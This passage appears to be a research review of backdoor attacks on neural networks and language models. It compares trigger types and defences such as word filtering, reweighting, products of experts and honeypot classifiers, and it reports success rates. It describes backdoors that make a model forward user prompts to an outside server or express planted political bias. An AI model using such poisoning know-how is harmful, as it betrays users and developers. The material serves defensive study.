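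Each half of the name added a little over 20 points, and both together added 67. "Bond James" worked much worse than "James Bond", so the model had learned something about the order. Near misses such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" still had some effect. The researchers attribute this to the model's embeddings, in which similar words lie close together.

They tested that idea by training on several names at once. The ASR of "James" alone rose from 43% to 71% when the extra triggers were names with embeddings close to those of "James Bond", but stayed at 43% when the names were more distant. Which words the model treats as one trigger evidently depends on which words it already represents as similar.

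Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, tested whether a backdoor stays confined to its trigger. They fine-tuned a separate 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for each of nine trigger phrases. The backdoor made the model forward the user's prompt to an outside server. Models trained with phrases that look like formatted instructions, such as "Answer Choices: (A)", forwarded 94–95% of prompts that contained the trigger and 0–18% of those that did not. Models trained with medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse" forwarded 28–29% of prompts without the trigger, close to the 32% forwarded by a model trained with no trigger.

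Lai and colleagues think length matters more than rarity, because the medical phrases are rare in general text and still leak. But one of those phrases, "presents to the emergency department", has more words than "Answer Choices: (A)", so the formatting, or the fixed position where such instructions appear, may matter more than length. A leak shows that the model failed to restrict the behaviour to the trigger, but it does not show how quickly the model learned it.

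### Topics as triggers

The trigger least like a fixed pattern is a subject, where any prompt about a certain politician or company sets off the backdoor. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compares such "semantically triggered" backdoors with "syntactically triggered" ones. In the paper, "syntactically triggered" means that the trigger consists of particular tokens, such as "honestly" or "truck", rather than a sentence structure.

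They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to express a bias about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Another language model then rated the negativity of its answers, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13. Attempts to make it more positive hardly changed the score, since it was already positive. The table gives the results for negative bias, averaged over the three subjects, in the runs where the poisoned answers contained only the biased text:

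| Attack | Trigger | 5% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 100% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | Several words together | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX | Words with altered embeddings | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Preference training | Topic | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Das and colleagues conclude that semantic triggers are generally more effective for negative bias. In a fair comparison, this would count against the shortcut explanation, because word triggers have a fixed form and topics do not. But the strongest attack, virtual prompt injection, used training answers written by GPT-4, while the other topic attacks used answers from Llama 2 itself. At 5% poisoning, virtual prompt injection scored 0.40 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.13, the same as no attack, although both use a topic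 as the trigger. The source of the answers may therefore matter more than the kind of trigger. The preference training score of 0.33 comes almost entirely from one subject, Joe Biden, for whom the score was 0.61.

The column for 100% poisoning is also ambiguous. Without ordinary examples in the training data, the model isn't trained to limit its negativity to the target topic. Ordinary fine-tuning had almost no effect when half of the data was poisoned and a strong effect when all of it was, so the model may have become negative in general. The score can't rule this out because it covers only prompts about the target topic. In *Homeopathic Learning*, where the trigger was a name, the backdoor disappeared when every example contained the name. The two results are compatible if Das and colleagues' model became negative in general instead of learning to associate negativity with the topic.

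### Real objects and triggers that are absent from training

The same question arises for images when the trigger is a physical object. Sunglasses cover different pixels in every photograph of a face, and their appearance changes with lighting and angle, so no fixed weighted sum of pixels will detect them reliably. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger and colleagues (2021) tested seven objects as triggers for face recognition, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. Well-chosen objects were highly successful triggers. Earrings were the main failure, which the researchers attributed to the earrings' position at the edge of the face, away from the features that the networks used to recognise people.

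The networks in that study had already trained on other faces, so they may have partly learned to detect something like sunglasses. The trigger's position also mattered because the pretrained network focused on the middle of the face. In Abad and colleagues' experiments with mostly frozen networks, the attack success rate also depended on how strongly existing features responded to a square.

Language models can even acquire a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) call this an inductive backdoor in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they then told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in the first film, which came out that year.

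Premise 1 of the shortcut explanation, that the trigger perfectly predicts its label in the training data, cannot apply here because the poisoned data contain no link between 1984 and bad behaviour. The model must have learned that link from text about the films before fine-tuning, and the new data only taught it which character to play. A theory of triggers as easy features in the poisoned dataset cannot explain this case unless it also takes account of earlier training.

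### Simple for a model that has already learned to read

The main reply is that simplicity depends on the model. A rule for detecting the style of the Bible would be very long if written in terms of letters. But a model trained on the Bible and thousands of imitations may already represent the style internally, and a single weighted sum of its internal activity may be enough to detect it. On this view, networks do learn the simplest trigger, but the features that are simple for a pretrained network include names, topics and styles.

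In *Malice in Agentland*, a meaningful trigger worked far better than a string of random tokens. For a language model, a style or topic would be more like the meaningful trigger, however many letters it spans. Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that the parts of a language model that respond to a trigger overlap with those that handle the choice of language. The choice between "per" and "RFC" differed between two models given the same examples.

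The adapter experiments used low-rank training, where a setting called the rank determines the capacity of the added weights, or adapter. With 25 poisoned examples, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* measured an ASR of 100% at rank 16 and 53% at rank 8, while clean accuracy was 96% at both. This suggests that the real task was simpler for this model to learn than the backdoor, perhaps because the model could already do most of it. That agrees with the reply's claim that simplicity is relative to pretraining, but it counts against premise 2, which says that the trigger is simpler than the features of the real task.

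The reply can explain any result if we infer whether the model already represented a trigger from whether the trigger worked. To avoid this circularity, researchers have to measure how simple a trigger is for a given model before poisoning the model, and then predict whether the trigger will work.

The study of writing styles went some way towards this. Before the poisoning, Qi and colleagues trained BERT to tell original reviews from rewritten ones, separately for each style. They used the result to choose the trigger, and then measured the ASR for all five styles on SST-2:

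| Style | Accuracy at recognising the style | ASR as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Romantic poetry | 93.1% | 91.6% |
| Shakespeare | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Song lyrics | 92.6% | 91.5% |
| Tweets | 78.4% | 72.3% |

The two columns agree closely, with a correlation above 0.99, although much of that comes from the tweets. The measure is independent in that it came first and could have failed to predict the ASR, but the two tasks are nearly the same. A model that can learn to recognise rewritten reviews when trained to do so will probably also learn to recognise them when a label depends on it. Any telltale words from the rewriting program also make both tasks easier, so the agreement does not show that BERT recognised style itself.

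A similar attempt for sentence structure worked less well. *Hidden Killer* trained a classifier to detect the rewritten structure from a model's internal activity, without changing the model. The classifier was 78.4% accurate for the LSTM, 96.6% for BERT and 93.2% for the BERT retrained on clean data. The paper calls these figures proportional to the attack success rates, which were 93.1%, 98.2% and 91.5%, but the order differs: the LSTM had the lowest accuracy but a higher attack success rate than the retrained BERT. The test also came after the poisoning, at least for the two versions of BERT, so it could not have served as a prediction.

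Another measure is how much the trigger differs from ordinary text. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) argues that a style works better as a trigger the more it differs from the rest of the dataset, and gives the Bible as an example of a distinct style. The results for rare sentence structures are consistent with this. Similarly, image triggers work best along directions in which clean images hardly vary. However, a trigger can differ from the data without being simple for the model. Random tokens, for example, are very different from ordinary text but made a poor trigger.

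Marty and colleagues' method for estimating the length of a rule is a better candidate because it can start from a pretrained model. The model would learn to predict whether a text contains the trigger, using a set of texts in which half do. A model that already represents the trigger needs few examples to learn to detect it, so the rule's estimated length in bits is low. The calculation uses neither the attacker's label nor the results of an attack.

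The number of bits a model needs to encode a trigger can then predict how many poisoned examples the trigger needs. Suppose a model needed 60 bits for the Bible style and 600 for the tweet style (both figures are invented). If each poisoned example saved 6.6 bits, as with the white square, 10 examples should be enough to make the Bible style worth learning, and 91 should be enough for the tweet style. If the tweet style turned out to need fewer examples than the Bible style, the reply would be wrong for that model.

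In such a test, the texts without the trigger should come from the same rewriting program, set to other styles. Otherwise, the measurement could reflect traces the program leaves in everything it rewrites, rather than the trigger style. The experiment should also use few poisoned examples and record the ASR throughout training, as in a fair comparison of image triggers.

The two adapters would be a good place to start. Before any poisoning, one could measure how hard it is for Qwen and Llama to detect "per" at the start of a prompt, and how hard it is to detect "RFC". If "RFC" is easier for Qwen and "per" is easier for Llama, simplicity relative to pretraining would have predicted a difference between the adapters that neither the trigger nor the training data can explain.

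## Removing the trigger's correlation from the training data

Measuring how easily a model detects "per" or "RFC" requires knowing that they are the triggers, and a defender with a suspect dataset doesn't know this. But if a trigger is a spurious correlation, tools for finding spurious correlations should find it too.

### Scoring every word

He, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this on text classifiers in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*. They started from Gardner and colleagues' argument that no word should predict a text's label by itself, so any word that does is suspect.

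Their filter first counts the training examples that contain a word $a$ and the share of them that have a label $y$. It compares this share, $\hat p(y\mid a)$, with the label's share of the whole training set, $p(y)$. For a word in $n$ examples, the z-score is

$$z = \frac{\hat p(y\mid a)-p(y)}{\sqrt{p(y)\,(1-p(y))/n}}$$

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. Suppose that half of the reviews in a dataset are positive, and that a word occurs in 100 reviews, all of them positive. Its z-score is

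$$z=\frac{1-0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/100}}=10$$

The filter then marks a word as suspicious if its z-score is at least 18 standard deviations from the average over all words. It deletes the training examples that contain a suspicious word and have the label that word predicts.

A second version does the same for grammar. A parser turns each sentence into a tree of phrases, and the features are the paths from the top of the tree to each word's part of speech. By default, He and colleagues filter by these paths first, then by words. Neither filter needs clean data or a trained classifier.

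The z-score measures how predictive and frequent a word is, not how simple it is. In a balanced two-class dataset, a word that appears in $n$ examples and predicts its label perfectly has a z-score of $\sqrt n$. If a word such as "dull" occurred in 1,000 reviews, 90% of them negative, it would score 25, compared with 10 in the example. The Qwen adapter learned its trigger phrase from 25 poisoned prompts, and a perfect predictor with that many occurrences would score only 5 if the labels were balanced. A model can therefore learn a trigger whose score doesn't distinguish it from ordinary words.

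### Before and after filtering

He and colleagues trained BERT separately on four datasets, poisoning 20% of each. One was a larger version of SST-2, with 67,349 training examples, and another was QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. The triggers were a fixed sentence, the sentence structure from *Hidden Killer*, and rare words such as "cf". The ASR of an unpoisoned model is the baseline.

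| Dataset | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | ASR, unpoisoned model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Words | 100% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 92.5% | 92.0% |
| SST-2 | Sentence | 100% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 91.9% | 92.6% |
| SST-2 | Structure | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| OLID | Words | 99.9% | 32.8% | 32.6% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| OLID | Sentence | 100% | 37.1% | 38.5% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
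| OLID | Structure | 99.9% | 59.3% | 59.0% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| AG News | Words | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| AG News | Sentence | 99.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| AG News | Structure | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| QNLI | Words | 100% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 91.2% | 90.4% |
| QNLI | Sentence | 100% | 5.2% | 4.2% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| QNLI | Structure | 99.1% | 19.1% | 3.9% | 89.9% | 90.1% |

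For inserted words and sentences, filtering brought the ASR to within 1.5 points of the baseline. Clean accuracy hardly changed, although the filter also deleted 3.5% to 37.6% of the clean examples.

The filter gave no protection against the sentence-structure trigger on AG News. It caught about 93% of the 21,600 poisoned articles, but the remaining 1,550 or so were enough to plant the backdoor. Another defence, which compares examples with a clean validation set, missed only about 240 and kept the attack success rate to 5.8%.

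On QNLI, the ASR also rose with the number of poisoned examples the filter missed. He et al. applied the word filter alone to data with 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the examples poisoned. Judging from their percentages, the filter missed roughly 4, 35, 50 and 100 poisoned examples, and the ASR was 4.4%, 5.3%, 7.2% and 19.6%, respectively.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the model. After both filters, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, had an ASR of 60.3% on QNLI, compared with BERT's 19.1%. The filters don't involve the classifier, so the same poisoned examples should have remained for both models. RoBERTa evidently learned more from them, which fits the idea that a trigger's simplicity depends on what a model has already learned.

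The word filter also helps test whether *Hidden Killer* planted a purely grammatical trigger. On three of the four datasets, individual words identified at least 98.8% of the texts with the structure trigger. On QNLI, filtering by words lowered the ASR to 19.6%, while filtering by grammar lowered it only to 87.2%. The rewriting program therefore leaves telltale words in nearly every text. These results don't show that BERT relied on those words, however, because deleting an example removes its grammar along with its words.

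Filtering removes both the trigger and its correlation with the label, so its success can't show whether a network learns a trigger because the trigger is predictive or because it is simple.

The defender also has to score the right kind of feature. When He and colleagues scored pairs of adjacent words instead of single words, the ASR of the inserted rare words stayed at 100%. A rare word inserted at a random position has a different neighbour each time, so few pairs occur often enough to get a high score.

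### A group with no examples

Many methods for natural shortcuts keep all the data but give some examples more weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training set into groups, usually by label and shortcut, and minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss. On Waterbirds, the group with the highest loss is typically a rare one, such as waterbirds on land. A network that relies on the background gets these images wrong, so giving them more weight pushes the network to rely on the bird instead.

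The poisoned CIFAR-10 set has no images with a white square and a label other than "airplane". Such images would teach the network to ignore the square. Giving more weight to the 500 images that have the square would only strengthen the backdoor.

The missing group also limits automatic searches. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns in text, each written as a short test that a computer can run. It keeps the patterns that correlate with a label, then checks whether the classifier uses them. The first check looks at examples where the pattern is present but the label is not the one it predicts. This works for the word "never", which is associated with contradiction in a standard dataset but also occurs with other labels. If a trigger always comes with the attacker's label, this check has no examples to use.

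Group DRO also needs a group label for each training example. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) avoids this by training a first model, treating the examples it misclassifies as a stand-in for the rare groups, and giving those examples more weight when training a second model. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that JTT still needs group labels for a small validation set.

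### When the first model misses the trigger

Few researchers have tested these methods on planted triggers. The most direct experiments are in *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put a white square on 1% of the images in Waterbirds and in CelebA, a face dataset where the task is to recognise blond hair. They chose these images from common groups and gave them the label of the rarest group's class.

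On Waterbirds, JTT's first model misclassified 98.5% of the poisoned images and 94.6% of the waterbirds on land, but only 5% of the images from the common groups. JTT therefore gave extra weight to nearly all of the poisoned images. The second model's ASR was 20.4%, compared with 0.5% in a control where the poisoned images received no extra weight. On CelebA, the ASR was 97.7%, compared with 0.3% in the control.

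JTT counted each of the first model's mistakes on Waterbirds 100 times. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, this raised the poisoned images' share of the training data from 1% to about 11%. In the control, extra weight on clean images reduced that share to about 0.1%. The comparison therefore shows that JTT's extra weight helps the attacker, but not how much worse JTT is than ordinary training, where the share would stay at 1%.

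A larger share of poisoned data does not always mean a stronger backdoor. To the researchers' surprise, the attack success rate rose to 66.6% when they counted the mistakes 20 times instead of 100.

A similar effect occurred with GEORGE, which groups images by clustering a trained network's internal representations and then applies group DRO. The smallest cluster contained 98.5% of the poisoned images and 93.4% of the waterbirds on land. The attack success rate was 15.8%, compared with 0.4% in the control.

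Differences in training may explain why these results seem to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that networks fit poisoned examples first. Their networks trained on 5,000 poisoned images, while Waterbirds had only about 48. JTT also trained its first model with a very low learning rate and strong regularisation, which can itself suppress a backdoor. Even after the first model trained for 200 epochs, the second model's ASR was 29.5%. CelebA had about 1,600 poisoned images, but the first model trained for just one epoch.

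Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues argue that realistic attackers can add only a few poisoned examples, which will be hard to learn. They also prove that, under certain conditions, poisoned examples have a higher loss than any legitimate group, so a loss threshold can't select a rare group without also selecting the poison. For example, if a model gives an easy group's correct label a probability of 0.95, it gives the opposite label only 0.05, so mislabelled images from that group have a higher loss than a rare group whose correct label gets 0.3.

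The proof, however, treats poisoned examples as ordinary images with the wrong label and no trigger, so it describes a first model that has not yet learned to use the trigger. Once the model has learned it, the loss on poisoned images falls and the argument no longer applies.

Defences that delete unusual examples can remove rare groups along with the poison. EPIc, which Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested, removed most of the poison from the training data but also most of the rarest group. On CelebA, accuracy on the group the model classified worst was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers protected rare groups from deletion.

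### Retraining only the last layer

A network trained on a shortcut may still have learned the intended features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) therefore retrains only the last layer, using held-out data with groups of equal size. A defender could retrain a backdoored network's last layer on clean data, but that data would contain no images with both the trigger and the correct label.

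*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) reports that retuning only the last layer on clean data removes backdoors when 10% of the training data is poisoned, but not when 1% is. The network represents triggered and clean images separately at the higher rate but mixes them together at the lower one.

This difference makes sense geometrically. If a trigger activates a direction that clean images never activate, training a new last layer on those images won't teach it to put weight there. If the trigger instead activates the features used to recognise airplanes, any last layer that can classify airplanes will also respond to the trigger. In the paper's experiments, encouraging the earlier layers to change lowered the ASR much further at low poison rates.

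There is even less evidence on last-layer methods that infer their own groups. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested one such method, AFR, but against an attack that mislabels one group of examples and uses no trigger. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack lowered accuracy on that group by 14.4% with AFR and 5.3% with ordinary training.

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* proposes training the earlier layers without labels first, so that they can't learn to associate the trigger with a class from the attacker's labels.

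### Deconfounded training

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, describe a backdoor in terms of cause and effect. The image $X$ should determine the label $Y$, but the attack $B$ changes both. It is therefore a confounder, a common cause that creates a misleading correlation. If the defender knew which examples were poisoned, a standard formula from causal inference would remove the attack's influence:

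$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_{B\in\{0,1\}}P(Y\mid X,B)\,P(B)$$

The notation $do(X)$ means setting the image directly instead of observing it, and $B$ is 1 for poisoned examples and 0 for clean ones. The defender can't observe $B$, so the researchers use a stand-in. They train a first network $f_B$ on the poisoned data for about five epochs, by which time its loss on poisoned images is almost zero but it is still learning the clean task. They then train a second network $f_C$ and give each example the weight

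$$w(x)=\frac{\ell(f_B(x),y)}{\ell(f_B(x),y)+\ell(f_C(x),y)}$$

If a poisoned image has a loss of 0.01 in the first network and 2 in the second, its weight is about 0.005. A clean image with a loss of 1 in both has a weight of 0.5. A further penalty pushes the second network's internal representation to be statistically independent of the first network's.

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks from 99.65% to 1.60%, compared with 4.53% for decoupled training. Clean accuracy rose from 85.14% to 87.00%. With 1% poisoned, the ASR was at most 1.13% for the four attacks tested.

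Both this method and JTT give more weight to examples that a first network gets wrong, but this method removed backdoors while JTT strengthened them. This is probably because the first network had learned the trigger here but had missed it in JTT's case, so the poisoned images got little weight in training the second network here and much more in JTT. The different datasets, poison counts and training settings could also have contributed, as could JTT's lack of an independence penalty. A cleaner test would keep the data fixed and change only how much of the trigger the first network had learned.

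Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence fails if the first network doesn't capture the trigger. On CIFAR-10, WaNet had the highest attack success rate after the defence, at 4.24%, and they suggest that the warp is harder for the first network to learn. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) considers this kind of defence promising for triggers such as accessories and background objects. But the defence's main experiments used patches, overlays and warps, and the first network could also fail to capture an accessory that it learns slowly.

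*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review, finds that backdoors and spurious correlations "largely remain separate domains" of research. It names only three works that connect them, including the z-score filter and deconfounded training. The review suggests that methods for learning invariant features, whose relationship to the label stays the same across environments, could also help against backdoors. These methods need the spurious correlation to vary between environments, but it does not vary within a single poisoned dataset where the trigger always predicts the same label. It might vary if the defender's data came from several sources and only some of them were poisoned.

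## Training a weak model to absorb the trigger

Deconfounded training trains its first network only briefly so that it learns mainly the trigger. A related group of defences uses a small first model instead. If the trigger is the simplest predictive feature in the data, a small model should learn it before learning much about the real task. The defender trains a larger model alongside the small one, in a way that discourages the larger model from learning the trigger, and then discards the small one. Unlike z-score filtering, this doesn't require the defender to guess whether the trigger is a word or a sentence structure.

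### Multiplying the odds

A product of experts combines two models by adding their log-probabilities. Let $p$ be the main model's probabilities for the classes and $b$ the weak model's. During training, the loss depends on the combined prediction

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \beta \log b)$$

where the softmax rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ sets the weak model's influence. After training, the defender uses the main model alone.

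With two classes and $\beta=1$, this multiplies the two models' odds. Each training step pushes up the main model's score for the assigned label in proportion to $1-\hat p_y$, where $\hat p_y$ is the combined probability of that label. Suppose the main model gives a poisoned example's label a probability of 0.5. If the weak model also gives it 0.5, then $\hat p_y$ is 0.5 and the push is 0.5, as in ordinary training. If the weak model has learned the trigger and gives the label 0.99, the push is only 0.01, a fiftieth as large.

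The protection weakens when the main model recognises the real content. If it gives the label "airplane" a probability of only 0.1 because the picture shows a frog, combining its odds with the weak model's odds of 99 gives $99 \times 1/9 = 11$, and the push towards "airplane" is 0.08. If it gives the label 0.01, the combined odds are 1 and the push is 0.5. Raising $\beta$ to 2 squares the weak model's odds and reduces the push in the second case to 0.01, but it also makes the main model learn less from clean examples that the weak model gets right.

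The formula does not determine which model learns the trigger. If the two train together, the weak model gets the same training signal multiplied by $\beta$, so a main model that learned the trigger first would leave the weak one little to learn. The defence works only if the weak model learns the trigger faster than the main model, so the defence's results are relevant to the simplicity claim.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) used this method against natural shortcuts. The main model was BERT, with 110 million parameters, and the weak model had 4 million. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of the weak model's 1,000 most confident mistakes, 46% were predictions of "contradiction", and nearly all of those involved a negation such as "not", a known shortcut that the model had found without help.

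Training BERT against a weak model that had already been trained and frozen raised accuracy from 27% to 56% on test examples where shared words point to the wrong answer, and lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.5% to 81.4%. When the weak model had 41 million parameters, however, ordinary accuracy fell to 28%, because the weak model already predicted so many examples correctly. The weak model must therefore learn the shortcut well without also learning to do the real task.

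In another test, Sanh and colleagues gave every training example a marker that usually indicated the correct label. As the marker's reliability approached 100%, the defence helped less, because few examples remained in which the marker was wrong. A backdoor trigger is just as reliable but appears in few training examples, so the main model can still learn the real task from the rest.

### The bottom layers of BERT

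Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, adapted the method to backdoors and called it denoised product of experts. The weak model is the first few layers of the language model they want to protect, and the two models train together. Denoising limits the harm from wrong labels. One version runs each text through the main model twice, with different units switched off at random, and penalises differences between the two predictions.

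The defender needs no clean data. To choose $\beta$ and other settings, Liu and colleagues look for training examples whose labels get a probability near 1 from the weak model but below 0.2 from the main model. They treat these examples as probably poisoned and prefer settings under which the main model predicts few of their training labels.

They poisoned 5% of the data with rare words or a fixed sentence, and 20% with the sentence structure from *Hidden Killer* or a mixture of all three triggers. These are the results for BERT with the version of denoising described above:

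| Dataset | Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, defended | ASR, unpoisoned model | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Words | 97.8% | 6.1% | 11.2% | 90.9% | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | Sentence | 99.8% | 12.6% | 21.9% | 91.3% | 91.5% |
| SST-2 | Structure | 95.8% | 23.0% | 25.2% | 89.7% | 88.9% |
| SST-2 | Mixture | 96.8% | 12.7% | 20.6% | 89.6% | 89.7% |
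| AG News | Words | 100% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| AG News | Sentence | 100% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 92.5% |
| AG News | Structure | 99.8% | 11.3% | 5.2% | 94.5% | 92.5% |
| AG News | Mixture | 99.9% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 90.8% |

On a third dataset, tweets labelled offensive or inoffensive, every ASR was within a percentage point of the unpoisoned model's. The defence also reduced the ASR of Llama 2 7B on SST-2 from 92–100% to 7–20%.

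A few layers of BERT can evidently learn these triggers, and the main model mostly doesn't learn them when the weak model does. But this doesn't show that an undefended model learns them because they are simple. The trigger was also a perfect predictor of the label in 5% to 20% of the weak model's training examples, and that alone might have been enough for the weak model to learn it. With the product of experts, learning the trigger no longer helps the main model reduce its loss, whatever the reason it would otherwise have learned it. The method's success is therefore weak evidence for the theory that inspired it, as with the defence that rescales frequencies.

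### A honeypot on the first layer

A more direct test compares how easily the trigger and the real task can be read from a model's early layers. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) froze RoBERTa and trained a small classifier on the output of one layer at a time, using SST-2 with 5% of the reviews poisoned. On the lowest layers, the classifier had a very low loss on poisoned reviews and a much higher one on clean reviews, whether the trigger was a meaningless word or the Bible style. With the word trigger, the classifier fitted the poisoned reviews within 300 training steps.

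Style is supposed to be an abstract trigger, but if a small classifier can detect it from the lowest layers, the rewritten reviews probably contain telltale words or short phrases. Tang and colleagues also suggest that existing text triggers inevitably leave traces in words, phrases or syntax.

Their defence attaches a small classifier, the honeypot, to the first layer and trains it with the loss

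$$\frac{1-f_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $f_y$ is the probability that the honeypot gives the assigned label and $q$ is 0.5. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's gradient by $f_y^{\,q}$. An example predicted at 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient, while one predicted at 0.04 keeps 20%. The honeypot therefore concentrates on the examples it already finds easy.

The honeypot trains for one epoch before the main model starts. The researchers then divide the honeypot's loss on each example by the main model's average loss over recent steps, and the main model skips the example if this ratio is below 0.1. For instance, if the honeypot gives an example's label a probability of 0.99, its loss is about 0.01. If the main model's average loss is 0.69, the ratio is about 0.015, so the main model skips that example.

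On SST-2, all four triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% against an undefended RoBERTa. The honeypot lowered it to 6.6% for an inserted word, 7.7% for a sentence, 20.9% for the Bible style and 22.9% for the sentence structure. Clean accuracy fell from about 94% to between 92.4% and 93.7%. Across four models and three datasets, the highest ASR with the honeypot was 30.1%.

The higher figures for style and structure don't necessarily mean that the honeypot missed more of those triggers. Liu and colleagues measured an ASR of 25.2% for the structure trigger on an unpoisoned BERT, so most of the remaining 22.9% could be ordinary errors on rewritten reviews.

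For inserted words, the ASR stayed below 10% with the honeypot on any of layers 0 to 3, but rose when the researchers moved it to layers 4 to 6. They attribute the rise to a smaller difference between what those layers contain about poisoned reviews and about clean ones. The defence thus relies on pretraining, which leaves the lower layers with good representations of words and phrases but little of the meaning needed to judge a review. This fits the view that simplicity is relative to what a model has already learned, but it is much weaker evidence about networks that start with random weights.

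### A shallow branch beside an image network

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* deals with that harder case. Images with a BadNets patch occupied a fairly separate region of the internal representation in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, but were mixed in with the clean images in a randomly initialised network. The defence adds a shallow branch of a few convolutional layers that runs from the image straight to the final classifier. The network's prediction is a weighted average of the probabilities from the shallow and deep branches, and the defender deletes the shallow branch after training.

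With equal weights, the shallow branch had a higher ASR and lower clean accuracy than the deep branch in the first few epochs. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* explains this through gradients. Poisoned images have gradients that are similar in direction, as in *BackdoorBench*, so they give both branches a consistent signal. The paper argues that the shallow branch is more sensitive to this signal because its structure is simpler. The shallow branch's attention layers also amplify the gradient in the part of the image containing the trigger.

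To check this, the researchers measured the gradient at the output of each branch under eight attacks. At initialisation, the two gradients were about equal in size. Over the next six epochs, the ratio of the shallow branch's gradient to the deep branch's stayed near 1 for clean images. For poisoned images, it rose above 20 with a BadNets patch and above 1,000 with two clean-label attacks.

These ratios depend partly on what the branches have already learned. When a network averages two sets of probabilities, the gradient at a branch's output is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the branch gives the assigned label. If the shallow branch gives "airplane" a probability of 0.9 and the deep one gives it 0.01, the ratio is about 9, even if the two are equally sensitive to the trigger. So the shallow branch's lead can produce a large ratio, as well as result from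 one.

In this example, averaging also protects the deep branch better than multiplying. The push on the deep branch's score for "airplane" is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 in ordinary training and 0.92 in a product of experts with $\beta=1$.

The shallow branch protects the deep branch only temporarily, because the deep branch eventually memorises the backdoor. With the shallow branch added but no other intervention, the average ASR over five attacks was 91% after full training. The complete defence adds four terms to the loss. They push the two branches' features and predictions apart, keep each branch away from what the other learned in the previous epoch, and hold the shallow branch to what it has already learned. With all four, the average ASR was 0.5%. The shallow branch's head start is evidence that it learns the backdoor faster, but by itself it hardly affected the final ASR.

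The full defence lowered a ResNet-18's average attack success rate from 94.5% to 0.4% across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poison rate. Average clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%.

Some of the attack success rates (ASRs) are suspiciously low. On a smaller network with a clean accuracy of about 90%, the ASR for a BadNets patch with "airplane" as the target was 0.00%. An unpoisoned network with the same accuracy would call about 1% of non-airplane images airplanes if its errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes. The defended network has probably learned to avoid "airplane" when the patch is present. In an example from the paper, the deep branch assigned a triggered image with near certainty to a class that was neither the attacker's label nor the correct one, an error that the ASR does not count. The extra losses reward the branches for disagreeing, which doesn't necessarily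 make the deep branch ignore the trigger.

The size of the shallow branch gives another test of simplicity. Against a patch or a blended picture, branches with one, two or three blocks all kept the ASR at or near 0%. The results were very different for WaNet, which warps the image, and Dynamic, which uses a different trigger for each image:

| Attack | No defence | One block | Two blocks | Three blocks |
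|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 92.3% | 81.7% | 1.3% | 80.4% |
| Dynamic | 85.0% | 86.3% | 1.1% | 65.2% |

According to the paper, the three-block branch failed even though it learned the trigger quickly, because the defence gives more weight to whichever branch is less certain, and the poisoned images therefore continued to train the deep branch. This failure was unrelated to the trigger's complexity. The one-block branch is more relevant because it was apparently too weak to learn these triggers reliably. The deep network learned them anyway, so a large model can learn triggers that a very small one can't learn reliably.

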